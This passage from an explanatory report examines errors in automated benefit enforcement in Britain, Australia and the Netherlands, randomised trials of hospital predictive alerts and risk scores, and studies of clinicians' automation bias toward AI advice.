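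HMRC started slowly, opening 200 to 400 enquiries a week, but it sped up before it had many results. By 14 September it had opened 1,999 enquiries and closed only about 250 of them. It opened more than 21,000 in the next six weeks. In *Child Benefit*, a parliamentary answer, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) said that HMRC realised in mid-October that removing the payroll check had led it to include the wrong people. Even so, it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, the most of any week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

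Over the next few weeks, HMRC trained the temporary staff to do a simplified payroll check and automatically restored 5,327 payments. It also apologised, set up a dedicated phone team and gave people another four weeks to reply.

### How many families were wrongly suspended?

The published counts differ widely.

| Figure | Date it refers to | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 17,048 | End of December 2025 | Payments that HMRC said it had resumed |
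| 12,800 | End of December 2025, as revised | Claimants confirmed as eligible |
| 14,156 (59%) | April 2026 | Claimants cleared by an enquiry or by the payroll check |
| "Over 8000" | June 2026 press release | Probably the 8,829 cleared by an enquiry |
| 14,400 (61%) | 27 July 2026 | Claimants confirmed as eligible |

HMRC gave MPs the first figure in January 2026. It later found recording errors, according to a summary of its March 2026 letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The early counts had included people HMRC had assessed but never investigated.

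The National Audit Office's press release says that over 8,000 genuine claimants lost their payments without warning. This figure seems too low, because the 5,327 people cleared by the payroll check had also lost their payments. The release also says that HMRC had confirmed 59% of the 23,794 suspended claims, or about 14,000, as eligible.

Early results also made the scheme look worse at finding ineligible claims than it was. The share of closed cases that had ended in a finding of ineligibility rose from about 8% in December to 39% by July. Families who still lived in the UK had a strong reason to reply quickly, while HMRC could close the cases of people who didn't answer only after the deadlines had passed.

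Most findings of ineligibility probably rest on people's failure to reply. Under the scheme's rules, HMRC ended the claims of anyone who didn't respond. Dunton reports that in January HMRC had 5,600 open cases in which nobody had answered its letters or calls, and that it deemed those people to have left the country. The number of people found ineligible rose from about 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February. A missing reply is better evidence of emigration than a missing flight record, since most families who had wrongly lost their money would get in touch. But some people don't reply because they are ill, have moved house or can't cope with a long form. The total had fallen to 9,300 by July, as some people successfully challenged the decision.

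### Savings, compensation and changes

HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. The shortfall came from finding about 9,500 ineligible claims instead of 20,475. The saving per ineligible claim was about £6,300 in both cases.

The savings are large, and the scheme did find thousands of payments that HMRC would probably have kept making. But HMRC could have made most of the savings without suspending payments at once. In 2026–27, child benefit is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Paying 9,300 ineligible families for one more month while they answered a letter would cost about £1.1 million if each had one child and £1.8 million if each had two. HMRC could have tried to recover that money.

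HMRC defended immediate suspension in an internal report of November 2025, which The Detail obtained through a freedom of information request. It argued that suspension protects public funds and prompts people to get in touch. Suspension probably does prompt contact, but HMRC could have had the same effect by warning people first and suspending only those who didn't reply. HMRC also described the data sharing as a success that worked "as expected". It predicted that about 64% of cases would turn out to be ineligible, but the final share was about 39%.

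HMRC restored and backdated the payments of eligible families. It had completed 76% of these cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so roughly 1,000 eligible families had to wait until 2026. It couldn't tell the auditors how long the average family went without money. Some parents told journalists about the stress of suddenly losing income and having to hand over bank statements and medical records.

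By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each on average. It presented the low total and the low number of complaints as signs that the effect on claimants had been limited. But claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, so the low total could also mean that few people applied. HMRC handled more than 22,500 phone calls about the first rollout, nearly one for every suspended claim.

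When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it made several changes:

- It gives families at least a month to reply before it suspends payments, and another month before it makes a final decision.
- It checks payroll records first.
- The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel.
- It excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and children born after the supposed absence.
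- The first letter has at most 18 questions, and claimants need two kinds of evidence instead of four.

The later rollout began with only 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked every case. Marks reports that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claims ineligible. That share may well rise, because ineligible claims took longer to close in the first rollout. He also expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government announced. HMRC is considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference, this time with checks to exclude absences from before the claim.

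MPs have criticised HMRC both for this scheme and for making too little use of data. *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* (Dunton, 2025) reports the Treasury Committee chair's criticism of the rollout. In March 2026, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, worried that the government wasn't doing enough to assure the public that it uses data on fraud appropriately. But the committee also accused the government of being too slow to adopt the technology, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). The committee then opened an inquiry into the child benefit case, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), and invited evidence until 3 July on how the government can manage the risks of trying new methods.

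### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Unlike the British travel records, which had gaps, the income totals used in Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) could be accurate and still give the wrong answer about what someone was entitled to. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data usually showed only their earnings over a longer period, often a year. The government compared this data with the income people had reported. If people didn't explain a discrepancy with evidence such as payslips, the government spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period.

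Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, 13,000 dollars in total. She has no work in the other half, claims benefits and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives 500 dollars a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits.

To see how this becomes a debt, suppose the full payment is 550 dollars a fortnight, the first 100 dollars of earnings don't count, and each further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents. Someone who earns 500 dollars in a fortnight should receive 350. The woman received 550 in each of 13 fortnights, so the calculation produces a debt of 13 × 200 = 2,600 dollars, although she owes nothing.

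A man who earned 500 dollars in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefits in 13 of them and reported no earnings would actually owe 2,600 dollars. His annual income and benefit record are the same as hers, so no calculation from those two records could distinguish their cases. Averaging treats both people as if they had earned steadily. That is correct for him, but many people claim benefits precisely because their earnings aren't steady.

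Officials had used averaging before, but they had also sought information from employers. Robodebt shifted that work to the people accused, who sometimes had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. This left officials with much less work, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the government had received warnings from the start. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that the proposed use of averaging didn't comply with the law. The proposal ministers took to Cabinet the next year didn't mention this advice. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal those rulings or apply them to everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the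 practice was unlawful, and the department left it in draft.

Ministers publicly insisted in early 2017 that the system was working. The government conceded in court only in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was invalid. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that about 433,000 people had been affected and that the unlawful debts came to more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars. The government repaid the roughly 751 million it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. The commission called the scheme "crude and cruel", and heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after being pursued by the government for debts.

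### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents have to pay part of the cost themselves. For years, officials demanded the entire year's allowance back from parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share.

Suppose childcare costs 10,000 euros a year, the allowance covers 8,000 and the parents can prove that they paid 1,500 of the remaining 2,000. The Dutch rule reclaimed the full 8,000 euros in such a case, even though the missing 500 euros is only 5% of the total cost. A proportionate rule might reclaim 5% of the allowance, or 400 euros.

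The tax administration also used a self-learning model to score applications for their risk of being incorrect, and officials reviewed the riskiest ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that officials received no explanation for high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

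The model influenced whom officials examined, but it didn't determine how much they reclaimed. Many families also came under suspicion without it. In the case that first exposed the scandal, officials had stopped the allowances of about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency of fraud.

The debts were so large mostly because of the harsh repayment rule, though the model caused some of the discrimination in who faced scrutiny. Under a proportionate rule, a wrongly high score would usually have led to some paperwork and perhaps a small bill. If officials had kept the harsh rule but picked applications at random, they would still have ruined families over small gaps in their records, but the burden would have fallen less heavily on people without Dutch nationality.

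Officials argued that the law gave them no choice, and the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. But in 2017 the National Ombudsman had already criticised the treatment of the 300 families and recommended compensation, and a legal adviser inside the tax administration had reached a similar conclusion in a memo. Her managers didn't act on it. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary inquiry blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the next month.

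### Why Britain corrected its mistake sooner

| | Britain | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was missing | Cancelled trips and journeys home by other routes | When in the year people had earned their income | Proof of part of a family's payments |
| Who had to prove their case | Parents, after losing their payments | People accused of owing money, sometimes years later | Parents, for their full share of the costs |
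| Time until the practice stopped | About three months | About four years | Many years |
| Could it be undone? | Mostly, through backdated payments | Partly, through refunds and cancelled debts | Partly, through compensation |

All three agencies treated a gap in the records as evidence against the person. They then asked that person to fill the gap, so the people who found paperwork hardest were the most likely to lose money they were entitled to.

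Britain may have corrected its error faster partly because HMRC stopped thousands of regular payments within a few weeks. Families noticed immediately and called HMRC, their MPs and journalists at about the same time. A debt from several years ago is harder to dispute, and each person who receives one may assume that it comes from a mistake in their own records or something they did wrong. HMRC also had payroll records that could clear thousands of people without their help. The Australian government had no fortnightly figures to correct its averages unless it went back to asking employers.

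The warnings also differed. In Australia and the Netherlands, lawyers told officials that their actions were wrong, but the officials carried on. The Home Office warned HMRC about the data, and HMRC designed its pilot to take account of the warning. The staff who later removed the payroll check knew that the data were unreliable, but the National Audit Office doesn't describe anyone objecting to the change before it took effect. HMRC's structure made an objection less likely. The people running the scheme didn't consult HMRC's customer service specialists, and the scheme's performance measures counted ineligible claims and money saved but had no target for how eligible families fared.

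## What have hospital trials of predictive alerts and scores found?

HMRC could count its mistakes because its enquiries eventually showed which families were eligible, but a hospital can't tell whether a patient who recovers after an alert would have recovered anyway. If the death rate falls in the year after a hospital installs an alert, the cause could be better staffing or a milder flu season. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients or wards get the alert, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

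Of five such trials, each with more than a thousand patients, two found fewer deaths with the system and two found no effect. The fifth found no effect overall, but at two of its six hospitals more patients died with the alert than without it.

### Kidney alerts and the deaths at two hospitals

In acute kidney injury, the kidneys suddenly become worse at filtering blood. About 15% of hospital patients have it, and staff record fewer than half of these cases. Wilson, Martin and colleagues tested whether a pop-up warning would help (*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, 2021). The alert appeared if a patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, had risen by 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest level of the past week.

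Software at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system randomly assigned 6,030 patients with kidney injury to alerts or usual care. In the alert group, the alert popped up whenever a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant opened the patient's record. A clinician who clicked to agree or disagree did not see it again for 48 hours. The alert linked to a menu that included blood tests, urine tests and scans but not treatments such as intravenous fluids.

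Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the usual-care group. The trial found no overall effect, but death rates differed between teaching and non-teaching hospitals.

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| Four teaching | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
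| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

There are good reasons to take the extra deaths at the non-teaching hospitals seriously. If the alerts made no difference there, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in a thousand. The usual-care group's death rate wasn't unusually low, since it was close to the 8.6% recorded among similar patients two years before the trial. Adjusting for differences in age, illness and other characteristics reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58, but the 95% confidence interval (1.08 to 2.31) remained above 1.

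However, Wilson and colleagues sorted the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, so one split may well look striking by luck. They had planned in advance to test whether the alert's effect varied between hospitals, and that test gave a much weaker result. Variation that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The table also shows roughly 27 more deaths than expected at the non-teaching hospitals and roughly 27 fewer at the teaching hospitals. If the extra deaths are taken as evidence that the alerts killed patients, then by the same reasoning the alerts may also have saved patients at the teaching hospitals, although the difference there is small enough to be luck.

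Nobody has found a convincing mechanism for the deaths. Staff ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the usual-care group, and too much fluid can be dangerous. But Wilson and colleagues looked for signs that the deaths were linked to fluids, drugs, specialist consultations, the type of staff who got the alert, or the number of other alerts, and found none.

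The size of the difference is also hard to explain. Deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals were 7 percentage points higher with the alert, while fluid orders across the trial rose by only about 4 points. If fluid orders rose by the same amount at these two hospitals, the additional orders would account for little more than half of the extra deaths, even if each one had caused a death.

Wilson and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as distraction. The trial generated 226,316 alerts, about 38 per patient, although staff never saw those for the usual-care group. Large hospitals may also have better safeguards against mistakes such as wrong drug doses, or an alert may make doctors feel they have to do something. The trial couldn't test these explanations.

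Chance remains a plausible explanation, and Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating". But they also write that the assumption of minimal risk, which was why the trial didn't ask patients for consent, "proved incorrect". That goes further than their evidence. An independent safety board reviewed the trial four times, but its analyses didn't separate the hospitals, so it could easily have missed a real danger at two small sites.

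Other research on kidney alerts shows why randomisation matters. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of the ten earlier non-randomised studies found better patient outcomes, while the three earlier randomised trials were less favourable. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. They found no reduction in deaths, but in the alert groups kidney injury got worse less often and more patients had dialysis.

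Wilson's team then tested a more specific alert, which warned doctors about drugs that can damage the kidneys (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*). The trial had more than 5,000 participants, and doctors who got the warnings stopped the drugs more often, according to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022). Patients in one subgroup did better, but that result calls for the same caution as the deaths in the earlier trial.

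### Accurate scores that changed nothing

The alert in the REVEAL-HF trial gave staff a forecast, unlike the kidney alert, which told them about a condition the patient already had. Ahmad, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*, asked whether doctors would treat patients differently if they knew the risk of death. The patients, 3,124 according to Healio (2022), were in hospital with acute heart failure at four centres affiliated with Yale. When someone entered orders for a patient in the alert group, the computer displayed that patient's estimated chance of dying within a year.

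In *Provision of 1-year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure* (Kim, 2022), providing the mortality data made no detectable difference. The two groups had similar rates of drug prescriptions, implanted defibrillators and referrals to palliative care, and they didn't differ significantly in readmissions within 30 days or deaths within a year.

Ahmad told Healio that clinicians don't know what to do with a risk score alone, and that researchers should produce recommendations for patients at each level of risk. He also accepted that many clinicians may have paid little attention to the alert, according to MDedge's *EHRs have no impact inpatient heart failure clinical choices or outcomes*. If doctors never read the score, the hospital should find a better way to show it, but if they read it and had no use for it, a more prominent display would waste more of their time.

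Another possible explanation is that the right treatment hardly depended on the predicted risk. If a drug helps patients at both 20% and 40% risk, a doctor has no reason to change the prescription after learning which risk applies. The trial can't show which explanation is correct. According to AJMC, Ahmad and colleagues add that the information may have helped a subset of patients too small for their trial to detect.

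MARS-ED, a trial at an emergency department in Maastricht in the Netherlands, recorded whether doctors changed their minds after seeing a risk score. The score, RISKINDEX, estimates the risk of death within 31 days from routine blood tests, age and sex. It had performed very well in tests at three other hospitals, with AUCs from 0.88 to 0.98, according to the trial's protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 1,303 patients to standard care with or without the score. Doctors examined each patient and drew up a preliminary plan before they saw any score.

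The score predicted deaths better than the doctors did. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for three questions about the doctors' own intuition, such as how severe the illness seemed. Its estimate was higher than doctors expected in 26.6% of cases and lower in 24.6%, but they changed the plan for only one of the 644 patients whose score they saw. Each group had 45 deaths, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar.

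The death counts alone couldn't rule out an important effect. In each group, 45 patients died, and the 95% range for the difference runs from about 2.6 percentage points fewer deaths with the score to about 2.9 points more. The unchanged treatment plans are much stronger evidence that the score had little effect on deaths. The score changed one plan in 644, so if it could affect patients only by changing their plans, it could have shifted the death rate by at most 0.16 points.

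The timing of the score may have contributed to this result. A doctor who has already made a plan might need a strong reason to revise it, so the score could have had more influence if she had seen it earlier, though that influence wouldn't necessarily have been good for patients.

Neither trial found harm to patients, who did about as well as they would have under usual care. But hospitals that pay for such a score may be wasting money and staff time.

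### Alerts followed by fewer deaths

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. Their randomised trial in Taiwan involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. If a patient's score was higher than 95% of the scores in a reference population, the physician received a report and a warning that the patient was at high risk. About 10% of emergency and hospital patients exceeded this cut-off, because they were sicker than the reference population.

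Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The benefit was concentrated among high-risk patients, whose hazard ratio was 0.69. More high-risk patients received intensive care in the alert group than in the control group.

A reduction of 0.7 percentage points means about one death prevented for every 140 patients. If all the benefit came from warnings about the riskiest tenth, the warnings prevented about one death for every 14 patients flagged, which would be an excellent result for a cheap test. But the range of uncertainty extends almost to no effect.

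Among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart-related causes with the alert and 2.4% without it. If a tenth of each group was at high risk, these are only about 2 and 19 deaths. Lin and colleagues write that they don't fully understand how the alert reduced deaths. Several of them may earn money if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the model, so an independent trial would be valuable.

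Nurses often notice subtle changes, such as paler skin or slight confusion, before a patient's vital signs change. They then check on the patient more often and write more notes, a pattern doctors may not notice. The CONCERN early-warning system applies a machine-learned model to this pattern to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial covering 60,893 hospital stays that randomly assigned 74 units at four American hospitals to use the system or continue as before. On units using CONCERN, a green, yellow or red icon appeared beside each patient's name, and staff could open it to see the reasons for its color. The icon didn't interrupt anyone's work or come with instructions, and the hospitals kept their existing rules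 for responding to patients who got worse.

Patients on units with CONCERN had a 36% lower risk of death after adjustment (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Their risk of sepsis was about 7% lower, but they were 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The paper also reports that their stays were 11.2% shorter, but its average stays of 157.9 hours with CONCERN and 172.7 hours without it imply a reduction of 8.6%, as does its adjusted ratio of 0.914.

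The effect on deaths is uncertain because the analysis followed each patient only until the first bad event. It counted 181 deaths with CONCERN and 265 without it. A patient who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and died there a week later counted as a transfer, not a death. Since CONCERN increased transfers, it would have lowered the death count even if it prevented no deaths.

By a rough calculation, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 counted deaths and 447 transfers at the usual-care rates. The adjusted results imply about 112 fewer deaths and 111 more transfers. The extra transfers could explain the whole reduction in deaths only if nearly all of those patients later died, which is unlikely. But some of them probably did, so the true reduction may well be smaller than 36%.

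Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, the trial would have excluded more dying patients from the CONCERN group than from the other group. The system may still have saved lives, but a count of everyone who died on each set of units, whatever happened to them first, would show more reliably whether it did.

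*Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025 with much the same results, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, and a correction followed.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals can adopt a predictive system widely before outside researchers have tested it on a large scale. Epic supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, and hundreds of them had access to the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers published a large test of it. In its own documents, Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

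In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* how the model had performed across 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63. At the cut-off they examined, it would have produced alerts for 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. By the threshold formula, acting on every alert would be worthwhile only if the gain from a correct action were more than seven times the loss from a needless one. A quick look at each flagged patient might meet that condition, but giving them all antibiotics would be harder to justify.

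Many of the correct alerts also gave doctors no new information. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 alerts. A later Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, found that the predictions the model made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis ranked patients little better than chance. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

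These studies found that the first version predicted poorly at one health system, but they didn't compare outcomes with and without the alerts, so they don't show whether it harmed patients. A weak model can still be useful if it prompts the right action. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in Cleveland, published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues combined Epic's warning with a message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with this arrangement and 3.0 hours without it.

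Epic has since released a second version of the model. In their 2026 test, Wong, Currey and colleagues found very different cut-offs, which suggests that hospitals still have to set the model up for their own patients. Validating predictions at more hospitals is clearly better than relying on the developer's figures, but it doesn't measure whether the alerts save lives.

### Why did some alerts help and not others?

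Staff responses to the alerts and scores fit the pattern of results better than model accuracy does. MARS-ED's score ranked patients well but changed almost nothing. The kidney alert was nearly always right, since only 11 of the 6,030 patients entered the trial because of a laboratory error, but it had no overall benefit.

| System | What staff saw | What they did differently | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
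| Kidney alert | A warning and a menu of tests | Slightly more tests and fluids | 8.9% in both groups |
| REVEAL-HF | Risk of death within a year | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| MARS-ED | Risk of death within 31 days | Changed one plan in 644 | 45 in each group |
| Electrocardiogram alert | A warning of high risk | More intensive care for high-risk patients | 3.6% with the alert, 4.3% without |
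| CONCERN | A green, yellow or red icon | More transfers to intensive care | 36% lower risk, counting deaths only as a first event |

An alert that works by changing treatment can save lives only if staff treat more patients, or treat them sooner, and the treatment helps. In both trials with fewer deaths, more patients went to intensive care. Doctors already knew how to respond to a patient who was about to get worse, so a warning may have been enough. They had no comparable response to a kidney alert, because acute kidney injury has many causes and, as Wilson and colleagues note, no proven general treatment.

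Changing what staff do doesn't always reduce deaths. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support. Eight improved at least one measure of the care process, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was getting worse or how closely they followed a protocol, but only two reduced deaths. One of the two tested a machine-learned early-warning system. This could be the CONCERN trial, since 21 of the 74 units in that trial were intensive care units. If so, the review adds only one trial with fewer deaths to the two described here.

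The effect of an alert or score also depends on whether staff would have acted without it. CONCERN may have helped because it showed doctors something that only the nurses knew. Rossetti and colleagues report from earlier research that it predicts deterioration up to 42 hours sooner than other warning systems, which would leave more time to act. The doctors in MARS-ED, by contrast, had just examined the patients themselves. They admitted 62.5% of patients to hospital, so many of those at high risk would probably have received close attention whatever their score.

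An alert may help even if most of its warnings are false alarms. In the electrocardiogram trial, about 10% of patients were at high risk and at most 4.3% of the control group died, so well over half of the high-risk patients would have survived without a warning. The alert still appeared to help. How much an alarm interrupts people could matter more than how often it is wrong. The kidney alert popped up repeatedly, while CONCERN's icon stayed in the patient list until someone looked at it. But the electrocardiogram alert also sent messages to physicians, and none of the five trials compared different ways of presenting the same warning.

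These trials give only limited support to this explanation, because it was drawn from five results after the fact and the trials also differed in their patients, countries, illnesses and length of follow-up. A score almost certainly can't save many lives if it hardly changes anyone's treatment. It's much less certain why some warnings changed treatment, or whether the additional intensive care was what saved patients. CONCERN counts against Ahmad's view that a risk score has to come with a recommendation, since its icon recommended nothing. A trial that randomly showed some doctors a score alone and others the same score with a recommended treatment would test his view directly.

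The two successful trials don't show that such systems usually save lives. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, combined randomised trials of systems that watch for deterioration outside intensive care. They estimated that the odds of death were 1.22 times as high with predictive models, but the 95% range ran from 0.61 to 2.31, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. They rated their confidence in this estimate as very low. Their calculation for deaths covered 13,716 observations, fewer than either the electrocardiogram trial or CONCERN, so it can't have included the full results of either. If those two trials are right, the estimate probably overstates the risk of death with the best systems, though it may still be a fair guide to what a hospital should expect from an untested one.

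## Do the people using a system catch its errors?

Most of the systems described so far leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to notice when the advice is wrong. That person might accept wrong advice, reject correct advice or misunderstand it. Reducing one of these failures can make another more common. Doctors who learned to distrust a risk score would follow fewer of its mistakes but also ignore more of its correct warnings.

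### Accepting wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may act on a system's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease), each treated differently, and a patient can have more than one. Each clinician worked through three cases without help and then six with a model's prediction for each cause. The researchers deliberately included three cases among those six that the model had got at least partly wrong. About half of the clinicians saw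 every prediction. For the others, the system withheld the suspect predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

| | No AI | Suspect predictions shown | Suspect predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The table covers only the suspect predictions, about 89% of which were wrong. Clinicians did worse when they saw these predictions than when they worked alone. They always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the drop from 62%.

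Physicians also follow wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians with error-free recommendations. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower than the other group's.

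All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice would have.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated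 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

Other studies report much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. The experts corrected a mistaken judgement after right advice only 29 times, so on this measure they would have done slightly better without the AI.

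*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the clearest results came from paid online workers who had little reason to check the advice. Low motivation is less of a concern in the medical experiments above, although even doctors may take less care over a written case than over a real patient.

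Studies that deliberately add errors to a system's advice show how people respond to the errors, but not whether the advice does more good than harm. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases and left GPT-4's mistakes as they were. Radiologists who saw its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), even though GPT-4 was wrong in a fifth of the cases. A diagnosis without reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses, did not clearly improve accuracy.

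When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time if they had seen its reasoning, and gave its first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time if they had seen its list of diagnoses. Some of them would probably have made the same mistakes unaided. It's also unclear how much seeing the reasoning would help outside this experiment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

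Warnings about specific answers may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave them new information about which answers to doubt, so this result doesn't show that they became better at finding errors themselves. The traffic light would also give false reassurance if all the models made the same mistake.

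### Rejecting right advice

People often reject advice that would have helped them. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at the US Military Academy tried to identify aircraft using advice from an AI. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice.

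Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied how caseworkers discuss a model's risk scores at work. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In a randomised trial, some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. The model used 460 variables from past records but nothing from the new report. Caseworkers looked at the score only after an initial discussion.

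The researchers transcribed 41 meetings about 207 reports, only some of which came with a score. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle of little use. One called middling scores "useless", and another said of a score of 12, "I don't know what that means."

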